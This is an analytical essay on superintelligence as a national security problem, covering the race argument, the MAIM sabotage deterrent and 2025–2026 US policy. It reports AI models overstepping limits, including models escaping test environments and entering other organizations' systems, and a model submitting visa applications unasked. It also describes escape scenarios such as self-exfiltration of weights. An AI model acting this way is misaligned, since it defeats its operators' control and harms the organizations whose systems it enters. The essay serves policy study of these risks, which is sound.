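# Superintelligence as a national security problem, and what security strategies assume about losing human control

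## Superintelligence, national security and the meanings of losing control

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2024, governments, think tanks and researchers have written strategies that treat it as a matter of national survival, comparable to nuclear weapons. They warn that humans could lose control, but they mean different things by this. Some fear that an AI's makers will be unable to switch it off, while others fear that it will work exactly as intended for a hostile government. Another group of researchers argues that people could lose their say over the economy, culture and the state without any AI revolt, a prospect they call gradual disempowerment.

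### What the word means

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their definition sets a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do a wide range of cognitive work at or above the level of a human expert. In the standard account, which The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) retells, an AGI improves its own algorithms, the improved version does the same, and superintelligence may follow before anyone notices.

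Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he described AI as "spiky", quick to advance in some skills and slow in others. A government that shares his expectation can't plan around a single moment of arrival and has to decide, skill by skill, when the danger has begun.

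In the United States, the word "superintelligence" has acquired a second meaning. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (September 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. This definition includes spam filters, so a federal document with "Super Intelligence" in its title may have nothing to do with machines smarter than people. The security strategies use the older, narrower sense.

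### What makes something a security matter

Governments deal with most technologies through ordinary politics, such as hearings, regulation, lawsuits and votes. When leaders declare something a matter of national security, the state becomes the thing to protect and rival states become the main threat. Leaders can then more easily use secrecy and force, which ordinary politics limits, and make decisions too quickly for public debate. Scholars of international relations call this move securitization and point out that it can succeed whether or not the threat is real, but only if an audience accepts the claim.

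Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same view of the world, in which no authority stands above states, so each relies on its own strength and has reason to fear a neighbor whose power is growing quickly. They argue that AI could change the balance of power because a country with enough advanced chips can run a workforce of AI agents, and because superintelligence would speed up every later military invention. Secrecy here means guarding a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, which a thief could copy and use to run the model. Speed means bringing AI into the economy and the armed forces before rivals do. Force ranges from covert interference with a rival's training run to physical strikes on its datacenters.

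Some of this outlook has reached official policy. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. Some defense thinkers want much larger changes. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which grew out of dozens of discussions with national security leaders, argues that the United States cannot stay secure under its current plans and calls for an adaptation as large as the one that made deterrence a cornerstone of national defense.

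*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the framing for turning choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival, which makes the case against regulation almost irresistible. The evidence includes AI companies' responses when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that openness and "technological dynamism" serve national security best. Companies that profit from an argument may still be right, but officials have reason to ask for evidence about the rival as well as about the size of the stakes.

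National security also raises the question of whom the state protects. The political scientist Barry Buzan argued in 1983 that security should cover individuals and the international system as well as states. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (June 2026) on AI in national security places the people and the state in a single chain of command, with the American people at the top, the President they elect below them, and the soldier in the field at the bottom. An AI that obeys the state also obeys the people as long as that chain holds, but if it breaks, the people can have no say even when the AI is perfectly obedient.

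### Three ways to lose control

In its broadest sense, loss of control is any outcome in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop important AI systems. The phrase covers at least three situations.

An AI system can escape its operators. Suppose a laboratory leaves an AI agent running experiments overnight, and the agent copies its own weights to rented servers in another country. The engineers shut down the original in the morning, but the copy keeps working, and no government controls it. Hendrycks and colleagues list uncontrolled AI as a threat to national security, alongside rival states and rogue actors such as terrorists. Giella reports that Wang has since said he finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, and that he has urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI.

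Even if a decisive AI stays under human control, that control may belong to a rival state. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine an AI company whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones. If a hostile government controlled that company, the model could search another country's power grid, banks and military networks for weaknesses faster than defenders could repair them. The AI would still follow its owners' orders, but everyone else would have lost the ability to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of such an advantage. In the milder one, a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. The extreme is a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that one state could impose its will on all others.

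People in general can lose influence over the institutions they live under. A welfare agency, for example, might let an AI system decide claims. The system is cheaper than the caseworkers and at first more accurate, so the caseworkers leave. A second system takes over appeals. Ten years later, no official can explain a refusal or knows how to reverse one, even though every step was lawful, both systems worked as instructed, and no foreign power was involved.

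Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, argued that the most immediate concerns about machine intelligence are about how bureaucracies and markets will use it. He was fairly calm about the strangeness of the new machines, since people once found bureaucracies and markets alien too and got used to them. When those systems failed, societies used auditors, inspectors and judges to check them. But these checks took centuries to develop, and Danzig expected machine intelligence to leave much less time for reflection. His history therefore supports some confidence that societies can learn to govern impersonal systems, but rather less that they can do it quickly.

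A policy can prevent one of these losses and make another more likely. A government that hurries to deny its rival a decisive AI has less time to test its own system, which makes an escape more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a state puts all states at risk if it loses control of its AI in a rush for superiority. Putting the best laboratories under military security makes theft harder and may allow closer monitoring of the AI systems, but legislators, journalists and voters would then see less of what the systems do, and for whom. Publishing model weights keeps power from concentrating in a few hands, but it also gives that power to rivals and terrorists.

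Danzig ran into this difficulty in his interview with ChinaTalk. He argued that nobody wants a private citizen to own an army the government cannot control, and that a superintelligence would be at least as powerful as an army. He concluded that the US government cannot take second place to OpenAI or xAI. He then asked who guards the guardians, and conceded that he had no satisfying answers.

### Ideas from the nuclear age

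Writers on superintelligence take much of their vocabulary from nuclear history, beginning with the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States feared that Germany would build them first. Hendrycks and colleagues put the project's cost at 0.4% of US GDP. In their view, several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already underway, but corporations are paying for them. The comparison suggests a race won by whoever concentrates money and talent soonest. It is less useful for thinking about control, because the makers of the bomb had to worry about who would own and use it, but not about whether it would follow instructions.

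In June 1946, while the United States was still the only nuclear power, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the United Nations. An international authority would monopolize the mining of uranium and thorium, refine the ores and run the nuclear plants. Inspectors would look for cheating, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto a punishment. The United States would dismantle its bombs if all other countries pledged to build none and accepted inspection. The Soviet Union, which could expect to lose most votes at the United Nations and was already working on a bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first. Talks continued into 1948 without agreement. The Baruch Plan remains the obvious precedent for putting superintelligence under international authority, but it is a discouraging one. It required the leading country to give up its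 advantage and its rival to trust it, and the two could not agree on who should act first.

Nuclear deterrence relies on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither has a reason to strike. This requires weapons that survive the first attack, such as missiles on hidden submarines, so Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI that could make the ocean "transparent" and reveal where the submarines are. They also propose a counterpart for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for a strategic monopoly.

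Nonproliferation aims to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states and to terrorists, largely by controlling materials. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can keep accounts of. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI chips to uranium, as a scarce physical input that governments can track. Model weights fit the analogy badly, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, and no inspector can be sure of having recovered every copy.

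### Superiority and accidents

Deterrence is meant to influence an enemy's choices, so it could not prevent a nuclear weapon from going off by accident. In 1966 an American bomber carrying hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares in Spain, and in 1968 another crashed near Thule in Greenland. Neither accident set off a nuclear explosion. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* credits the long record without an accidental nuclear detonation to simple mechanical devices and the design principles of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Roughly, engineers shielded the firing system from stray energy, made it respond only to a signal that an accident could not imitate, and chose parts that would stop working in a crash or fire before the shielding failed. Designers of modern AI have no safeguards this simple to rely on.

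Danzig made accidents central to a security argument well before the current strategies appeared. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he accepted that the US military had strong reasons to seek technological superiority but denied that superiority amounts to security. A technological lead is usually justified as a way to deter enemies, but deterrence, he wrote, "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". He argued that new, complex and opaque technologies that interact with one another will produce accidents, unforeseen effects and openings for sabotage. Rivals soon acquire them too, often with lower safety standards, and the number of risky interactions grows. He therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and thought that the American security establishment would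 "lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions. He judged keeping "humans in the loop" to be a safeguard of little and declining benefit.

He proposed three modest remedies. The military should plan for accidents with some of the energy it puts into planning for attacks. Engineers should design systems to fail gracefully from the outset, because the insecurity of digital networks shows how hard it is to regain control of a technology once everyone depends on it. The United States should also help its opponents control their own technologies, through agreed reporting systems, shared contingency plans and treaties, since a pathogen or an AI system that escapes in one country can do damage in another.

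The argument rests on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems, and Danzig admitted that no one could reliably estimate the risks. A defense secretary who accepts the argument still does not know how much of a lead to give up for safety, or whether falling behind would be worse. The argument also covers only machines that go wrong, so it does not apply to the welfare agency whose systems all work as designed.

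By 2025 Danzig was urging the Pentagon to move faster. He told ChinaTalk that whoever first gets a powerful model can repair their own software before others attack it, or plant weaknesses in an opponent's, but that the advantage does not last. He still had the older worry. He said that if an opponent's AI system launched a cyberattack, he would not know whether the attack was deliberate or the equivalent of a laboratory leak, and somebody would still have to decide how to respond.

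## The case for winning the race

The argument for racing starts from a prediction that somebody will build superintelligence soon. If that is right, a democracy can only build it first or live with whatever a rival builds. People who argue this way usually accept that the technology is dangerous, and many count the danger as a reason to be ahead, because a country with a comfortable lead can stop to fix a problem without being overtaken.

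Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays totaling about 165 pages. He had worked on the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI systems smarter than people. He later founded an investment fund that invests based on his predictions.

### From automated research to a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner began by measuring how fast AI was improving. The computing power behind the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms contributed about as much, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. Developers were also getting more out of finished models, for instance by giving them tools or letting them reason for longer. Between 2019 and 2023, these gains took OpenAI's models from roughly a preschooler's ability (GPT-2) to a bright high-school student's (GPT-4). He thought that by about 2027, another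 jump of that size could produce models able to do an AI researcher's job.

AI could then speed up its own development. A leading laboratory had perhaps a few hundred people on its core research. Aschenbrenner estimated that with the chips it would own by 2027, it could run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers around the clock. Chips for experiments would still be scarce, so progress would not speed up in proportion to the labor, but his argument holds even if the speedup is far smaller. If a millionfold increase in research effort made algorithms improve ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and systems at about human level could become vastly superhuman in that time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear the same process, call it intelligence recursion.

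If AI packs decades of military research into a year or two, a one-year lead would matter far more than it does in ordinary times. Aschenbrenner compared the resulting gap to the one in the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons two or three decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed much of the Iraqi army and lost about 300 soldiers. He expected the advantage to extend to nuclear weapons, since a military with superintelligence might find an enemy's submarines and disable its missiles before launch, which would give it a strategic monopoly.

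He also thought it mattered enormously who held the monopoly. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. A dictator who controlled superintelligence could replace them with AI that need never refuse, and so might rule indefinitely.

### The Project, and how to spend a lead

Aschenbrenner did not trust private companies to manage the development of superintelligence. He thought their security was so weak that China could steal the essential algorithms, and later the model weights, and wipe out the American lead. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge through a program he called "the Project". The companies might work as contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon, but the core researchers would move to a secure facility and answer to a government chain of command. He preferred this to leaving a chief executive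 in charge, because American government has courts, elections and two centuries of practice in limiting whoever commands the armed forces.

Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of the lead for safety work. He called controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem, though he expected researchers to solve it. Developers had been training models largely by having people rate their answers, which stops working when people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. He proposed using the first AI systems able to do research to work out how to control their successors. These first systems would still be close enough to human level for people to check. During the months of fastest progress, the Project would give a large share of its chips to this work and slow down if necessary. He thought it would have time for this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month lead.

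The United States would use the rest of its lead to negotiate a settlement. Once China could see that it would lose, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and not to interfere with the Chinese government. In return, it would ask for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner doubted that an earlier treaty would hold, because a state that broke it could reach superintelligence quickly, which would give it a decisive advantage.

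### A Manhattan Project for AGI

A version of the proposal reached Congress within six months. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2000, made it the first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report. The Commission asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring ...". It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most writers would call superintelligence.

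The Commission suggested that Congress authorize and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and datacenter companies. It also suggested that the Secretary of Defense give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which orders American manufacturers must fill first. Despite its name, the program would therefore have left the work with companies, whereas in the original Manhattan Project the government owned the plants and controlled the secrets.

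Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, and that China was racing toward AGI. The commission's recommendation depends on there being such a race. Its report described China's large investments in AI but gave little evidence that Beijing had a program to build AGI in particular. If China was mainly trying to put ordinary AI into its factories and armed forces, an American crash program might prompt it to start racing toward AGI.

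Aschenbrenner had devoted a chapter to the problem of control, but the Commission's recommendation did not address it. The recommendation included no safety research, no test for the finished system to pass, and no plan for a system that its operators could not direct. The word "acquiring" suits a bomb or an aircraft carrier, which stays under its owner's control, but a superintelligent system might not.

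### American policy, 2025 to mid-2026

The federal government has adopted the aim of winning, but it has announced no project to build superintelligence. It came closest in November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His executive order describes the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025) and places America in "a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). The mission is a scientific platform that will train models on federal datasets and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. This resembles the automated research in Aschenbrenner's forecast, but the order directs it at science in general rather than at building the next generation of AI.

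Trump set the direction in July 2025 with an AI Action Plan whose title begins "Winning the Race". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) says the plan includes nearly a hundred federal actions to accelerate innovation, build infrastructure at home and lead in diplomacy and security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also cites the removal of "onerous regulations" that it says hold the country back.

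The Action Plan briefly addresses control. It calls the inner workings of the most advanced systems "poorly understood" and says this makes their behavior hard to predict. It therefore recommends a research program, under the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (finding out why a model does what it does), control and resistance to attack. It also recommends that the government test advanced models for national security risks, especially whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But the plan treats unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI where lives are at stake. It does not discuss a system that works against its operators, or what the government would do if one escaped their control.

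In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to protect AI companies from a patchwork of state laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". The danger it addresses is the cost of complying with different rules in different states, and the risk of losing human control over AI is not part of this reasoning.

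Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, is more concerned with security, but it focuses on threats from outside the laboratory. Its stated policy is to harden computer systems "against external threats" and protect American inventions from "theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026). The order also encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials could use the month to look for dangerous abilities, but the order gives them no power to hold a model back. It expressly does not authorize "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. Senator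 Mark Warner complained that the administration was belatedly redoing work it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* also directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, including by "employing AI agents". This covers a thief who sends an agent to steal data, but it fits poorly when an agent acts on its own and breaks in without anyone asking it to.

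### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Companies soon disclosed incidents of that second kind. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which models had reached beyond their environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links these disclosures to the wording of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026.

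The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones, to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its makers intend, during both training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
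- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The clause about unintended access is the closest federal policy has come to addressing an AI that escapes its operators. It applies to behavior models had already shown, and it covers training as well as use, which matters because a dangerous system could escape before anyone sells it. In Mascellino's account, however, the accord creates no regulatory requirements. It leaves safety standards to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly to establish them. Until they do, the accord gives outside auditors no common benchmark for judging whether a company's procedures would contain a model trying to escape. The accord also names no ability or test result that would require a company to stop training,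 and every report goes to the company's own board. If the controls fail and the board decides to continue, the accord gives no public official the authority to overrule it.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text is consistent with Amodei's reading, since it allows that laws might eventually be sensible. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance nonetheless praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

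The executive order of the same day made "Super Intelligence" the official name for AI and gives the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. None of the order's reported provisions concerns keeping AI under human control. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord therefore covers the frontier models that companies already sell and, despite its title, has no special provisions for machines vastly smarter than people. Trump came a little closer to that subject on December 4, when he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful", as Giella reports.

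Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration sees AI primarily as a security matter.

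The Force adopted its charter on October 15. This started a 120-day window, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". That last phrase could refer to an AI that disobeys its maker or to a company's duty to answer for what its product does, and these need different remedies.

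The Force has been firmer about reporting. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules). In the Force's first case, an Anthropic model under test had acted in an unplanned way by submitting visa applications. So the government now expects to hear about such events. Stan's account of the meeting mentions no power to shut a system down, and the members discussed no new laws or rules.

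### What the argument takes for granted

A race to superintelligence is worth winning only if the winner can control what it builds. Otherwise, the leading country is just the first to lose control. The Commission assumed without comment that the winner could keep control. Aschenbrenner argued for this, and his case depended heavily on it, because he expected armies and economies to rely before long on systems whose work no person could follow.

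The companies in the race are not sure of their control either. Basu notes that on the day the companies signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both facts make it hard to assume that the winner will automatically have control, though neither proves that control is impossible.

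The argument also assumes that control by one's own state is the safe outcome. Aschenbrenner wanted China to lose because he feared what a dictator could do with perfectly obedient AI, but an elected leader who wanted to stay in office could use obedient AI soldiers just as well. He recognized this danger and relied on the Constitution to prevent it. The Constitution gives the United States a better starting position than a one-party state, but its protection would depend heavily on courts and legislators, who would have to supervise a secret project they might not understand. Winning the race also wouldn't help the people in the welfare agency whose AI systems all obey the law and follow instructions.

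### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Much of the case rests on the claim that a lead can give a project time to work on safety, because this makes racing look like a precaution. The claim is plainly right in simple cases. If an American project is twelve months ahead and discovers that its newest system deceives its testers, it can work on the fault for nine months and still be three months ahead. With only a two-month lead, it would have to either carry on with the fault or let its rival pass.

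But the leader has to know how long its lead is, and governments have been badly wrong about this. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the next month, using a design closely based on what spies had taken from Los Alamos. An AI project that believes it is twelve months ahead, but might be only three, can safely use only three months of that lead. Aschenbrenner's answer was much tighter security, which would make theft harder but would not reveal how far the rival had come on its own.

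Rapid progress makes a lead more valuable, but it also means the leader gives up more by slowing down. If AI research runs at ten times its present speed, each month of delay loses ten months of progress at today's pace. Aschenbrenner could reply that safety research would speed up as well, so automated researchers might do years of work on control in a few months. This holds only if people can trust the automated researchers, which are themselves the AI systems people are trying to control. His plan eases the difficulty by starting with systems that people can still check and having each generation help supervise the next. No one has shown that this would work all the way to superintelligence, and an early mistake could pass unnoticed from one generation to another.

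The leader must also be willing to stop. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany, the Manhattan Project's original rival, was nowhere near a bomb, but the project went on. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the Germans had given up, and he is usually described as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. The people in charge had the lead they wanted and did not use it to slow down, though the example is imperfect because the war with Japan gave Washington other reasons to continue.

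OpenAI's history offers evidence both for and against the idea that a company with a lead will use it for safety. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it was well ahead of its competitors, and tested and adjusted the model until releasing it in March 2023. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to the team on which Aschenbrenner worked. The team broke up in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote as he left that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". By then Google and Anthropic had models about as good as OpenAI's.

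Someone who favors racing can accept all of this and still count it as support, since companies became less careful as the lead shrank. On this view, American companies were racing one another, so none of them could use the country's lead to slow down. A single government project would end the domestic race and let one authority decide when to slow down. This is a serious argument, but it supports Aschenbrenner's Project better than current policy. The United States has kept the companies in competition and asked them to police themselves. If one of them pauses for nine months, its American competitors can overtake it even if China is years behind.

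The remaining reply is that although a lead may not make a country careful, a country that has fallen behind has little say in how carefully the leader behaves. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against slowing down together, which advocates of an international halt prefer because they think racing is self-defeating. It also leaves open whether two states that both reason this way would end up with less time than either wanted. Even if the argument holds, using a lead for safety requires somebody to decide in advance which test result would justify a pause and how much of the lead to give up for it. The AI Action Plan does not settle either point, and neither does the accord as Mascellino describes it.

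## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Aschenbrenner expected China to accept a settlement once it saw it would lose the race. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would sabotage the American project before then, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is their attempt to use this threat as a deterrent, since a government has little reason to start a project that it expects its rivals to sabotage. It is the main part of the strategy they published in March 2025, which also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists (nonproliferation) and keeping the country strong (competitiveness).

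### Why a rival would not wait

Chinese leaders would have reason to stop an American crash program to build superintelligence whether or not they expected the Americans to keep control of it. If the Americans kept control, China would survive only on American terms. If they lost control, the AI would threaten China along with everybody else. Officials in Washington could reason the same way about a Chinese program.

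The argument therefore appeals to people who disagree about the technology. An official who trusts the rival's engineers to control a superintelligence will fear conquest, and one who doesn't will fear that the AI will escape control, but both can support sabotage. Promises of peaceful use do little to reassure either official. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. Such an assurance also covers only what the government intends, not what an AI it cannot control might do.

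Sabotage also has to be feasible, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it is much easier than defense. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM is already the default, and that it requires governments to recognize their situation but not to sign a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes much the same system of mutual threats and accepts that states may end up with it if they agree on nothing else.

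### The escalation ladder and the rules for using it

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that states could use to apply pressure. It begins with espionage and rises to covert sabotage, which the target may mistake for bad luck. Next come overt cyberattacks, then physical attacks on datacenters or the power plants that supply them, and finally broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. Escalating in stages gives the target a chance to back down before the damage grows, and lets the attacker show resolve without firing a missile. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They say they are not recommending attacks, and compare themselves to the analysts who studied mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war.

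The nuclear standoff needed deliberate upkeep, and they expect the same of this one. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. By analogy, states would agree not to fortify their largest datacenters, and would build large datacenters far from cities. They would tell one another in advance which steps they might take, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would also get better at disabling AI projects through cyberattacks, so they would not need missiles.

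A government would have to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a company running chatbots for the public. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Human inspectors might learn trade or military secrets, so an AI system could instead examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying. Eventually, states might install joint off-switches.

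Several of these measures deliberately keep AI projects exposed, which puts MAIM at odds with ordinary computer security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only ballistic attack would be left as a threat, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. A company that improved its security only to keep out thieves would unintentionally remove the options short of ballistic attack.

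### Three routes to losing control

Half of the argument for MAIM is the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe accidental, intentional and structural ways this could happen.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an intelligence recursion as the most worrying accident. This is the self-accelerating research that Aschenbrenner predicted, once it runs without human researchers. In the paper's example, 10,000 copies of an AI that works at 100 times human speed do the work of a million people.

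They give several reasons why people would probably lose control of such a process:

- Controlling it requires control of the first generation, and today's safeguards are only moderately dependable.
- Engineers cannot rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking the disaster they want to avoid.
- The AIs keep changing, so a safeguard that works on one generation may fail on the next.
- Thorough human review would help, but it would hold the machines to human speed, and a country in a race would be tempted to skip it.

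They conclude that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start a full-speed recursion, even with the best existing safeguards. This is a judgment, and they offer no experiment or numerical estimate to support it. They disagree here with Aschenbrenner, who thought a country with a comfortable lead could get through the process safely.

Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in an AI race would accept a risk of 10% or more, over 30,000 times Compton's limit, if the alternative was defeat.

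Somebody could also release an AI on purpose. ChaosGPT, an early AI agent with instructions to cause harm, achieved nothing. A far more capable agent might copy itself to datacenters around the world and steal money to pay for its expansion, much as North Korea finances itself through cybercrime. A single person could release it, perhaps out of conviction rather than malice. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about insiders who believe that everyone should have access to the technology or that AIs should be free.

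Hendrycks and colleagues call the structural route to losing control "erosion of control". In their account, it starts with competition and involves no accident or culprit. If a freight company's managers check every decision its AI system makes, a competitor that skips these checks will be faster and cheaper. The careful company then has to stop checking or lose its customers.

Dependence then reinforces itself. AI systems start with emails and paperwork and go on to run departments and supply chains, and business becomes so fast and complicated that only more AI can keep up. After a while nobody can reverse this, because people have lost the skills to take over again and switching the systems off would be like switching off the power grid. Finally, governments cede authority. An army that removed its AI would be no match for one that kept it, so the state has to rely on automated defenses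 even if its leaders would rather not. Officials may still sign the orders, but the AIs have effective control.

The paper emphasizes that people give up power in this scenario without anyone seizing it. They do so through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. The welfare agency whose caseworkers have all left is a small example of this. So this paper, at least, counts gradual loss of control as a threat to national security in its own right.

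### Nonproliferation

Deterrence works on governments because they have cities and datacenters to lose. It is less reliable against terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep terrorists from getting the most dangerous AI.

They would require sellers of advanced chips to obtain licenses that identified the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip could also time signals from several landmarks to estimate which country it was in, and shut down if someone had smuggled it abroad. They hope China would cooperate out of self-interest, as Russia did after the Soviet collapse, when an American program helped it secure loose nuclear and chemical material.

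Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights to be secure enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group or a disloyal employee, but they would not try to keep out the best state spies. Doing so could take years and would drive away Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. It would also make a rival more nervous about what was going on inside those companies. They worry more about publication than about theft by a superpower, because anyone can use published weights forever. They therefore favor an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

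The remaining safeguards apply to AI services that their makers still control. Companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who legitimately needed risky abilities. The government would test these protections, and companies would be partly liable if someone used their AI to cause a catastrophe.

### Competitiveness, and keeping people in charge

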